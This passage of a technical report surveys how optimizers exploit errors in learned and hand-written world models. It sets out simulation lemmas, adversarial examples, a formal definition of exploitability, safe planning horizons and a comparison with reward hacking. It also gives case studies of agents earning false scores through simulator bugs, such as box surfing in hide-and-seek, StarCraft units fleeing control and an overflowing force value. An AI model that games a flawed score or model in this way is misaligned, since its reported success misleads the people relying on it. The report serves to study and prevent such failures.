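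The lemma depends on δ, the error at the worst state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that this maximum is hard to achieve or assess in practice, whereas training minimizes an average over the data. A model that is perfect on 999 cases in 1,000 and completely wrong on the last has an average error of 0.001 but a δ of 1. With γ = 0.9, the lemma then allows the forecast to be wrong by up to 9 out of a possible 10. Dann and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model is 99 percent accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

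Compounding errors also make one-step tests a poor guide to long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three learned world models on the same planning task. Their one-step errors, relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves, were 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12. With the larger of two step budgets, planning over the longer distance succeeded 80, 14 and 26 percent of the time, so the least accurate model did best. The models also differed in how much of the past they used as input, which could explain the result instead. Luo and colleagues report that some researchers limit compounding errors by running a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

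### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Researchers have studied the difference between average and worst-case error most thoroughly in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), such alterations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. The paper also observes that the mathematics does not require a malicious attacker. Any search that rewards the classifier's mistakes can find these alterations.

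Ordinary testing can miss errors of this kind entirely. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point was on. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its decision boundary still crossed the spheres in many directions, so it misclassified some points on them. The essay concludes that a function can be almost always right on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search.

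The main defense is adversarial training, in which developers search for harmful alterations during training and teach the classifier to resist them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones on two standard sets of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3 percent when an attacker can change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On the harder ImageNet set, the figures are 78.8 and 62.1 percent, with changes of up to 4 steps. The best ordinary models correctly label 99.5 percent of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet. Adversarial training therefore lowers average accuracy, and an attacker limited to tiny changes still causes many errors. Brau and colleagues cite a projection that raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74 to about 90 percent would take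 around 10³⁰ computing operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the model that reached 74.

Larger changes expose further errors. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to create 1,008 images, each of which made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's answers 49 to 51 percent of the time on images that targeted it, compared with 65 to 72 percent on images that targeted other classifiers. Part of this gap comes from the design, because only one of two disagreeing classifiers can match a person's answer. But a classifier that shared people's categories could still have scored about 86 percent on images that targeted it. Testing a classifier only on images that targeted others would have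 overstated how well it matched people.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* is more hopeful about robust training. It cites experiments in which small changes designed to fool robust classifiers also changed what people saw, and takes this as a sign that better methods and more computing could remove most such errors. Reznik and colleagues reply that the same result can occur when a classifier and people agree only in part.

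Some classifiers come with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter their answer. This is a true worst-case bound, but Brau and colleagues caution that it establishes stability, not correctness. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the proof guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for every image within that size of change. A world model would need a bound on its error, which is harder to get because nobody has a complete description of the world to compare it with.

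### When the optimizer stays near the data

A defender of ordinary testing can reply that these worst cases need not matter. If the new policy behaves much like the one that collected the data, it will mostly visit the same states, and the average error there is the right figure to look at. Luo and colleagues present a second simulation lemma that makes this precise. For rewards between 0 and 1,

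|J_T(π) − J_T'(π)| ≤ [√2 γ √m + 2√2 √k] / (1 − γ)².

Here m is the model's average error on the data, measured as a KL divergence, and k is the largest KL divergence between the new policy and the data-collecting policy in any state. The formula no longer includes the model's worst-case error. The remaining worst-case term is k, which developers can calculate if they have both policies in software. This is an advantage over δ, which depends on unknown facts about the world.

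However, the formula permits very little change. With γ = 0.9, the second term stays below 1, a tenth of the highest possible return, only if k is at most 0.0000125. A robot that chose the left corridor half the time while collecting data could then choose it at most about 50.25 percent of the time. The bound is probably too cautious for most real systems, but this lemma does not justify a larger change.

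The reply also assumes that the world still behaves as it did during data collection and that rewards have an upper limit. The limit matters because a small KL divergence does not protect against the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. If people collected the data by driving the robot themselves, their policy has no explicit formula, so k has to be estimated.

The optimizer must also remain near the data throughout its search. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that draws its first candidate actions from patterns in recorded behavior. The paper proves that the model's one-step error on those first candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for any mismatch between the distributions of the candidates and the training data. The planner then draws new candidates around the ones that score best, and the bound does not directly apply to these.

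Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is strongest where planning has the least to add. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when C for the best policy is close to 1, the data already resemble expert behavior, and imitating them may be enough.

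## A formal definition of model exploitation, and when it can be avoided

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between a policy's predicted and true returns. But a planner mostly uses a model to compare policies, and small prediction errors can be enough to reverse a comparison, while large ones don't always do so. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation in terms of these comparisons. It proves that nearly every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and it calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal can exceed a chosen size.

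### Two policies in opposite orders

Take a task with fixed states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and let Π be the set of policies the optimizer may choose from. The transition models T and T' are *exploitable* if Π contains two policies π and π' such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π') and J_T'(π') > J_T'(π).

In the fire door example, π is the main corridor, which is faster in the building, and π' is the back corridor, which looks faster on the map.

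This notion of safety is ordinal, meaning that it depends only on the order of the returns. A map that doubled every travel time would still rank every route correctly, even though its predicted times would be far off. But an error in just one leg can reverse the ranking of two routes with similar travel times.

Roboticists who test policies in learned simulators already check both properties. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team used a video model to predict how often eight robot policies would succeed at tabletop tasks. The predicted success rates were too low, but the model ranked the policies accurately. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models with a conventional simulator. One ranked eight policies exactly as the simulator did, while the other put several in the wrong order and underestimated the three best by 12 to 18 percentage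 points.

Good results on eight policies don't show that the video model's rankings will stay accurate once policies are optimized against it. The policies in the Google DeepMind test had learned from human demonstrations, not from practice inside the video model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a modeling artifact.

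### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

Suppose the care home robot passes two junctions on every trip and can take a shortcut at each. It takes the first shortcut with probability p and the second with probability q. On the map, each shortcut saves 2 minutes. In the building, the second saves only 1. Without discounting, the average saving is

2p + 2q on the map, and 2p + q in the building.

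Lowering p by 0.03 and raising q by 0.04 increases the average saving by 0.02 minutes on the map but reduces it by 0.02 minutes in the building, so the old and new policies form an exploiting pair.

The general proof uses the same picture, with each policy as a point and each model's return as a height at that point. The gradient is the direction in which the return rises fastest. In the example, it is (2, 2) on the map and (2, 1) in the building. Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. No such step exists where the gradients are positively proportional, meaning that they point the same way.

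*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, with finitely many states and actions, two models T and T' rank all policies identically if the gradients of their returns line up throughout a small region of policies. In this setting, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and if the gradients of two such functions line up throughout a small region, they line up everywhere. Moving between policies that are equally good under T therefore never changes the return under T', and any policy that is better under T is also better under T'.

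If two models rank the policies in Π differently, a reversal exists, provided that neither model is *trivial* and Π contains an *open set*. A trivial model gives every policy the same return. An open set is a policy together with all the policies that small enough changes to its action probabilities could produce.

The set of all policies that depend only on the current state meets the second condition. So does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, so the theorem still applies when an optimizer considers only good policies. In the shortcut example, one policy has p = 0.99 and q = 0.95, and another has p = 0.96 and q = 0.99. Both come within 0.12 minutes of the best possible saving, on the map and in the building, but the policy that saves more time on the map saves less in the building.

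However, the reversal involves a difference of only about one second. A planner that searches the map exhaustively will always take both shortcuts, which is also the best policy in the building. The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that an optimizer will choose the policy that is worse in reality.

The assumption of finitely many states and actions also excludes most robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. A neural network with fewer adjustable weights than there are states can produce only a thin slice of all possible policies, and that slice contains no open set. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees reversals, though they are still likely, because one occurs at any point where the two gradients point in different directions along the slice.

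### The comparison with reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for objectives. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) keeps the environment fixed and calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking, but one that counts only the attic can reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

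Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is also unavoidable on any policy set that contains an open set. Their proof relies on the return being linear in the rewards, so doubling the reward for a room doubles that room's contribution to the return. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because changing one of them alters where the robot is at every later step. The argument from ratios of polynomials doesn't require linearity, so it covers both rewards and transition probabilities.

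Any exploitable pair of models can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards. In the fire door example, we can keep the correct travel times and add a reward that offsets 3 minutes of travel whenever the robot uses the door. The back corridor then scores −18 and the main one −19, as on the faulty map. The reverse conversion can fail, for example when the reward depends only on which button a machine presses and each policy has one button that it always presses. Rewarding the wrong button reverses the ranking of the policies, but no error in the model of what happens after a press can reverse it.

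The results for rewards and transition models also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is a nontrivial proxy reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing the true order of any two, for example by treating two unequal policies as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition missing from their theorem and shows that transition models have no such guarantee.

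This loss is less serious than it sounds, because no model in the counterexample can be exploited. The counterexample has three policies: one earns a reward at every step, one never earns a reward, and one earns a reward in only one of two states. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can differ from the truth in its ranking, even harmlessly.

A finite set of policies can be safe in practice. If the robot must either always or never take each shortcut, it has four policies, which save 0, 2, 2 and 4 minutes on the map and 0, 2, 1 and 3 in the building. The map ties two policies that differ in the building, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. More generally, whenever two policies' true returns differ by more than twice the largest prediction error, the model ranks them correctly. Large sets rarely have gaps this wide between every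 pair of policies. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and many will have nearly equal returns.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are harmless, a designer may want to rule out only the larger ones. T and T' are *ε-exploitable* if two policies exist for which

J_T(π) − J_T(π') > ε and J_T'(π') − J_T'(π) > ε.

Adding these inequalities shows that the prediction errors on the two policies must sum to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. If no policy's return can be wrong by more than ε, a reversal of this size is impossible. The tight simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr gives the largest possible error in terms of δ, the model's worst-case error at a single step. Setting that error equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon 1 / (1 − γ) gives the *safe horizon*:

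H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most H. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11. With δ = 0.0001 and the same ε, H = (2 + √40,000) / 2 = 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

Part of the reason is that ε stays at 1 while the highest possible return, which equals the effective horizon, grows. A reversal of 1 is an eleventh of that return at a horizon of 11 but only about a hundredth at 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to an eleventh of the highest possible return, the same equation simplifies to H = 1 + 0.1/δ, and the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

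| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1/11 of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a rule that is easier to remember: reversals larger than ε are impossible if the effective horizon is below √(ε/δ). For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this threshold is 10 instead of 11.

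The exact formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it keeps working and can move in two ways. One is safe, and the other carries a 1 percent chance per step of a permanent breakdown. In the model, the safe way carries this risk instead. At an effective horizon of 11, always moving the safe way is worth 11 and always moving the risky way is worth 10. The model swaps these values, so the reversal is exactly 1.

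Most models are not wrong in such a damaging way. The paper works out three-state examples with γ = 0.9, where no return can exceed 10. For one pair of models with δ = 0.64, the formula allows a reversal of up to 8.52, and the largest actual reversal was 4.35. Another pair had a larger error, δ = 0.81, but its largest reversal was 0.66. The square-root rule is useless for errors this large, since it allows a reversal of 81 for δ = 0.81.

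The greater difficulty in realistic problems is that δ is a worst-case error. A single completely wrong prediction makes δ equal to 1, and the safe horizon is then 1 + ε, which is two steps when the tolerance ε is 1.

### Planning over a shorter horizon than the task's

When a task's horizon is longer than the safe horizon, an agent can plan with a lower discount factor than the task specifies. The guarantee then applies only to the shortened return. If the task has an effective horizon of 100 and the agent plans with a horizon of 11, the later rewards it discounts away could be worth up to 89 out of 100.

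Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already studied this trade-off for models estimated from limited data. Their agent plans with one discount factor, and they score the resulting policy with the task's own. Let h* be the task's effective horizon and h the planner's. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy falls short of the best one, with probability at least 1 − p, by at most

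(h* − h) + 2h² √[ln(2SAN / p) / (2n)].

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the data include each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planner's horizon under some transition model. The first part of the bound is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as h grows. The rest is the loss from errors in the model, which grows at least as fast as h squared.

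N also grows with the horizon. A planner that considers only the immediate reward normally chooses the same policy whatever the model predicts, while at long horizons almost any policy could rank best. A shorter horizon therefore leaves the planner fewer policies to choose from, and so fewer chances to choose one because of an error.

The bound is a weak guarantee. With ten states, two actions, a task horizon of 100, 10,000 samples of every action in every state, and p = 0.05, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 10, where it still allows a loss of about 95 out of 100.

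The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and a task discount factor of 0.99, and fitted models to between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose with more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent can choose the discount factor by testing its plans on held-out data, and that this did nearly as well as using the best fixed value for each amount of data.

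These random problems offer rewards in every state, which favors short horizons. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant ward needs a horizon long enough for that reward to affect its plan.

### A single verified policy

A verifier often certifies just one policy, and the inevitability theorem does not show that this policy is unsafe. The theorem implies that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the certified policy need not be in that pair, and the search may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own result. They are less worried about policies that are truly good but score badly, because an optimizer is unlikely to find complex ones. An agent learning to wash dishes, for example, will probably not discover how to solve climate change. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), which shares three authors with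 the exploitation theorem paper and follows up on it, adds that exploitation in practice is concentrated where the model is uncertain. It leaves open how to connect lower prediction error with a formal guarantee against exploitation.

A correct ranking does not guarantee that a certificate is true. A map that halves every travel time ranks all the routes correctly, but a route certified to take 18 minutes will take 36. The fire door map ranks the two corridors wrongly, but a certificate that the back corridor takes less than 25 minutes would still be true, since the trip takes 21.

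A certificate depends on how accurately the model predicts the certified policy's return. The simulation lemma limits the error in this prediction, and when the policy is fixed, its proof needs δ only for the states and actions that the policy reaches. If that δ is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 11, a policy with a certified return of 9 will earn at least 8 in the world. Engineers can therefore certify a policy even if the model is inaccurate about states and actions the policy never reaches. But they must establish δ for the policy the optimizer chose, because a model that is accurate along other policies' paths may be inaccurate along this one's.

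## Errors that optimizers have found in hand-written physics simulators

Optimizers have repeatedly earned high scores by exploiting unnoticed mistakes in hand-written simulators, even though engineers can read every line of the code. These mistakes are easier to study than errors in neural networks because engineers could often trace a false score to one rule or calculation.

Most of the accounts come from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, in which a program keeps the best-scoring designs, copies them with random changes and repeats. The organizers sent these researchers a call for anecdotes and selected the 32 from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and the people who submitted them became coauthors. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna,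 Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers machine learning more broadly. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and come from the scientists themselves, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts.

Collections like these show that exploits take many forms, but not how common they are, because the editors chose striking cases and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. They may also miss some exploits, because researchers usually fix such bugs and leave them out of their papers, as Lehman and colleagues point out, and because an exploit that made a robot only a few percent too fast might pass for a good design.

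### Free energy from the time step

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that some early swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts, which gave them extra energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic.

To move the simulation forward, Sims first used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each small time step. A swinging body part changes speed all the time, so the method carries it slightly too far. The simplest case is a part on a frictionless spring, with position x, speed v, frequency ω (in radians per second) and step length h. The update is

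x → x + hv, v → v − hω²x,

which multiplies the part's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, although the true energy never changes. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in that second. A part that twitches ten times a second ends up with about 50 times the energy it started with. The method was good enough for typical motion, but selection for fast swimming favored the creatures that moved in the way it handled worst. Sims's published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step.

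*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes similar trouble. Around 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine that usually took steps of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved forces and speeds too great for the engine to resolve at that step length, and errors accumulated until their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had to count the engine's warnings and stop simulating any creature that caused too many. They thought evolution would almost inevitably run into such weaknesses. Their searches were small by modern standards, with about 300 creatures per generation and at most 100 generations.

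In another experiment, the optimizer could change the length of the time step. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of several materials. To save computing time, their simulator took longer steps for robots with fewer cells, on the rule of thumb that such robots are more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

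To see why a long step helped, suppose the simulated ground acts as a spring of strength k that pushes back only on objects that have sunk into it. No ground force acts on a cell that is just above the ground when the step begins. If the cell is moving down at speed v, it can be as much as vh below the surface by the end of a step of length h. The spring then pushes it out with an energy of up to ½k(vh)², even though the cell did no work against the spring on the way in. A step ten times as long can therefore add a hundred times as much energy. Smaller robots were simulated less accurately, so Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for the time step.

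### Contacts that throw objects

Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code. If a creature struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers video outtakes from the project that show unexpected methods of cheating.

Current simulators still make errors in modeling contact between objects. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined five robot benchmarks after noticing that objects sometimes shot out of containers where a robot had just placed them. In one episode, a robot released a can inside a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second within a single step.

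The fault was traced to PhysX, the physics engine used by several of these benchmarks. PhysX calculates the distance between two objects using small triangles, and it treats any triangle below a fixed size as having no area. Pieces of a thin basket wall can fall below that size. The engine then calculates that the can and the wall overlap, typically by about 21.5 millimeters, when they are actually about 15 millimeters apart. It removes the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 meters per second.

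No optimizer had searched for this error, and it mostly hurt the robots' performance. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the 44 failures by one policy, LingBot-VA, included a false contact. After Zhou and colleagues changed the threshold, the policy's success rate in new trials was 98 percent, up from 89 percent. But the error sometimes helped. LingBot-VA had 19 successes that included a false contact, and 10 of them became failures when the team replayed the same actions with the sudden push slowed down. An algorithm trained on the benchmark's score would have been rewarded for those 10.

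The error also changed the ranking of five policies. The original engine put one called HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked the policies in the same order as tests on a real robot. A model is exploitable, by definition, if it produces this kind of reversal.

Unlike the anecdotes, this audit shows how often the error occurred. Across all 50 tasks in the benchmark, 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes had such an event. On two benchmarks that use a different engine, MuJoCo, the figure was 7 in 700, and the objects moved slowly. Nobody had optimized these policies to cause the error, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a strong search would find it.

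### A number that overflowed and atoms in one place

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a brake that stops aircraft on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A design scored well if it stopped the plane with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect designs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected a long search.

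The error arose because computers store numbers with a limited range. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding 1 returns it to zero. Feldt's simulator had a similar limit on the force it calculated when the hook catches the cable. Some designs produced a force so large that the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress, although such a force would be disastrous on a real carrier. Ordinary braking stayed far below the limit, so testing the simulator on sensible designs would not have revealed the problem.

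A model can also leave out a law of nature. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between carbon atoms. An evolutionary search returned an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out and ran the search again. The second search found another low-energy arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

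Lehman and colleagues list this case under badly specified objectives. Under this report's definitions it is model exploitation, because the physicists wanted low energy and the model gave the wrong energy for atoms in the same place. The formula had passed its tests on the arrangements that physicists thought worth testing.

### Forces from nowhere and missing boundaries

Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Dharna and colleagues describe three exploits from the project, each with a different cause.

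The first version of the playground had no outer edge. The hiders got a head start, so they picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area.

Later, the hiders learned to lock the ramps so that the seekers could not use them to climb into a shelter. The seekers responded by moving a box next to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the hiders. A person couldn't do this, because walking pushes back against the surface underfoot. But the simulator moved agents by applying a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box could propel itself and carry the box along. The error was in the model of how agents move, so correcting every collision would not have fixed it.

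The hiders also found a fault in the contact physics. When they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at just the right angle, it went through the wall, and the seekers could no longer reach it.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test based on the video game StarCraft II, learning agents each control one unit in a small battle. Rewards rose in early experiments, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in player, which was good at fighting, then took over the units. The mistake was in the connection between the learning program and the game, since the researchers had assumed that the agents would control their units throughout. They fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary of the area.

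### Correct physics with the wrong objective

Some equally odd results come from the scoring rather than from an error in the simulator. Sims evolved creatures to walk and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Some became tall, rigid towers that fell over, and a few added a somersault to travel farther. A real tower would fall the same way, so a perfect simulator would also have given it a high score. Sims changed the test to let creatures settle before scoring began.

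When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first scored them by the height of their center of gravity, and some became tall towers that did not move. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some creatures became long poles with heavy heads that tipped over and swung their feet into the air. In Taylor and Massey's experiments, some creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their center of mass without swimming.

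A useful test is whether the behavior would earn the same score in the situation the simulator represents. Sims's tower would, but his twitching swimmers would not. Dharna and colleagues instead classify some cases by how they were repaired. They write that the StarCraft case would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had added a penalty and left the boundary unchanged. But a penalty can discourage an exploit without making the model more accurate, so the repair does not always show what caused the exploit.

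Their category of environmental weaknesses also includes more than simulator errors. In one example, an experiment removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls. The simulated humanoid dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly ever touching the floor. The movement is surprising, but nothing in the account suggests that the physics was wrong.

### A circuit that became a radio

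Searches run on real hardware, without a simulator, can fail in similar ways. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a physical board of switches and transistors. They left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm.

One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signal was stable enough over that time to score well.

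The objective was partly at fault because it rewarded amplified noise and checked for steadiness too briefly. The designers also had not accounted for radio waves from computers elsewhere in the room. A circuit simulator with the same parts would have left out these waves too, and a proof about the circuit diagram would not have covered them.

In an earlier experiment by Adrian Thompson, the objective was sound, but the evolved circuit still used physics that no designer had planned for. After 5,000 generations of testing on a physical reconfigurable chip, it could perfectly distinguish two signals of different frequency. But it worked only at the temperatures in the lab and relied on peculiarities of that one chip. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, apparently because they had been affecting it electromagnetically.

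### Measured losses from simulation to reality

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the robotics version of the optimizer's curse the *simulation optimization bias*. This bias is the average top score found in the simulator minus the best true performance any policy could achieve on average, and it is never negative.

The usual practical measure is the success rate, though *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) cautions that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies on a cheap robot arm and in a detailed simulation of it, using the same 45 object arrangements in both. Four were neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The fifth was a language model that wrote control code and used one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5,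 for grasping.

| Policy | Successes in simulation, out of 45 | Successes on the real arm, out of 45 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Every policy did worse on the real arm, but their ranking stayed the same. Model exploitation probably doesn't explain most of this loss. The networks had learned by imitating people who drove the simulated arm, so no optimizer had searched for actions that scored well in the simulator. Some of the loss occurred because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and the arm knocked it out of place.

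A simulator that ranks robot policies correctly on one setup may not do so on another. Hickok cites a comparison with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER, a simulator designed to rank robot policies, produced a ranking that agreed only weakly with the real one.

A simulator can also hide large differences between policies. *SimRetract* (2026) trains a robot in simulation to take over a retractor, a surgical tool that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. Eight versions of the system grasped the tool in 80 to 96 percent of simulated trials but in 22 to 90 percent of real ones. Removing a mask that marks the instrument in the robot's view lowered the success rate from 94 to 88 percent in simulation, but from 90 to 22 percent in reality. A developer who relied on the simulator might have dropped the mask as unnecessary.

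The nine grasping policies in *HANDFUL* (2026) all did well in simulation, with an average success rate of 94.7 percent, but their results on the real robot varied widely. Policies that made more stable contact with the object lost less of their performance on the real robot. This fits other evidence that contact is a weak point of simulators, although it doesn't show which error was responsible.

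Policies can also do better in reality than in simulation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a dish-stacking policy succeeded in every real trial but in only 34 percent of simulated ones. Hickok notes that studies of this type mostly take policies trained on real data and test them in a simulator, which may explain the difference, since policies tend to do better in the environment they were trained in.

These comparisons measure the total error, and exploitation is only part of it. To isolate exploitation, researchers would have to measure the gap between a policy's simulated and real results before and after optimizing it in the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) comes closest, by varying how much extra training policies received on simulated data. A little extra training made the policies' simulated results better predictors of their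 real ones, but too much could fit the policies to quirks of the simulator and make its results less reliable, so the study recommends an intermediate amount.

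## Errors that optimizers have found in learned world models

Robert Feldt could trace the false scores of his aircraft brakes to one number that rolled over to zero. Errors in a learned world model can seldom be traced to a single number, because the model's predictions come from thousands or millions of weights that a training algorithm adjusted together.

### Thin data and smooth errors

Learned models tend to be wrong where they had little data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of a 10-by-10 maze on 500 recorded moves each, and the models predicted about 88 percent of moves correctly. One wrong prediction can let a path pass through a wall. Their paper illustrates this with a path that reaches the goal in three steps, when the real route takes seven. A maze is small enough to check every move and map the errors, but nobody can do that for a model that generates video.

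Correcting one error can also create others, because the same weights produce every prediction. In a test on the puzzle game Sokoban, extra training meant to improve a model raised its average error from 0.038 to 0.043.

The errors are also easy to search for. A neural network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so a computer can calculate the gradient of the predicted return, which shows how to adjust each action to raise the score. The predicted return is the true return plus an error, so

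gradient of predicted return = gradient of true return + gradient of error.

An optimizer that follows this gradient raises the predicted return by exploiting the model's errors as readily as by improving the true return. It also needs few model evaluations. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a gradient planner that evaluates its world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for a standard planner that samples candidate actions at random. Gradients are less useful over long predictions. In tests on a simulated pendulum, they became much noisier as the planning horizon grew, and more so in the learned model than in the true simulator.

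### The fireballs that never formed

The best-known early case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. In the scenario, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

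Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict whether the player would die and a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers. A small controller then chose the moves, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted its 1,088 weights to maximize survival time inside the model. The controller played the real game only after this training.

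In early experiments, the algorithm found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. Even when a fireball began to form, the player could move in a way that put it out. These movements have no such effect in the real game. They led the model into states far from its training data, where its predictions were wrong.

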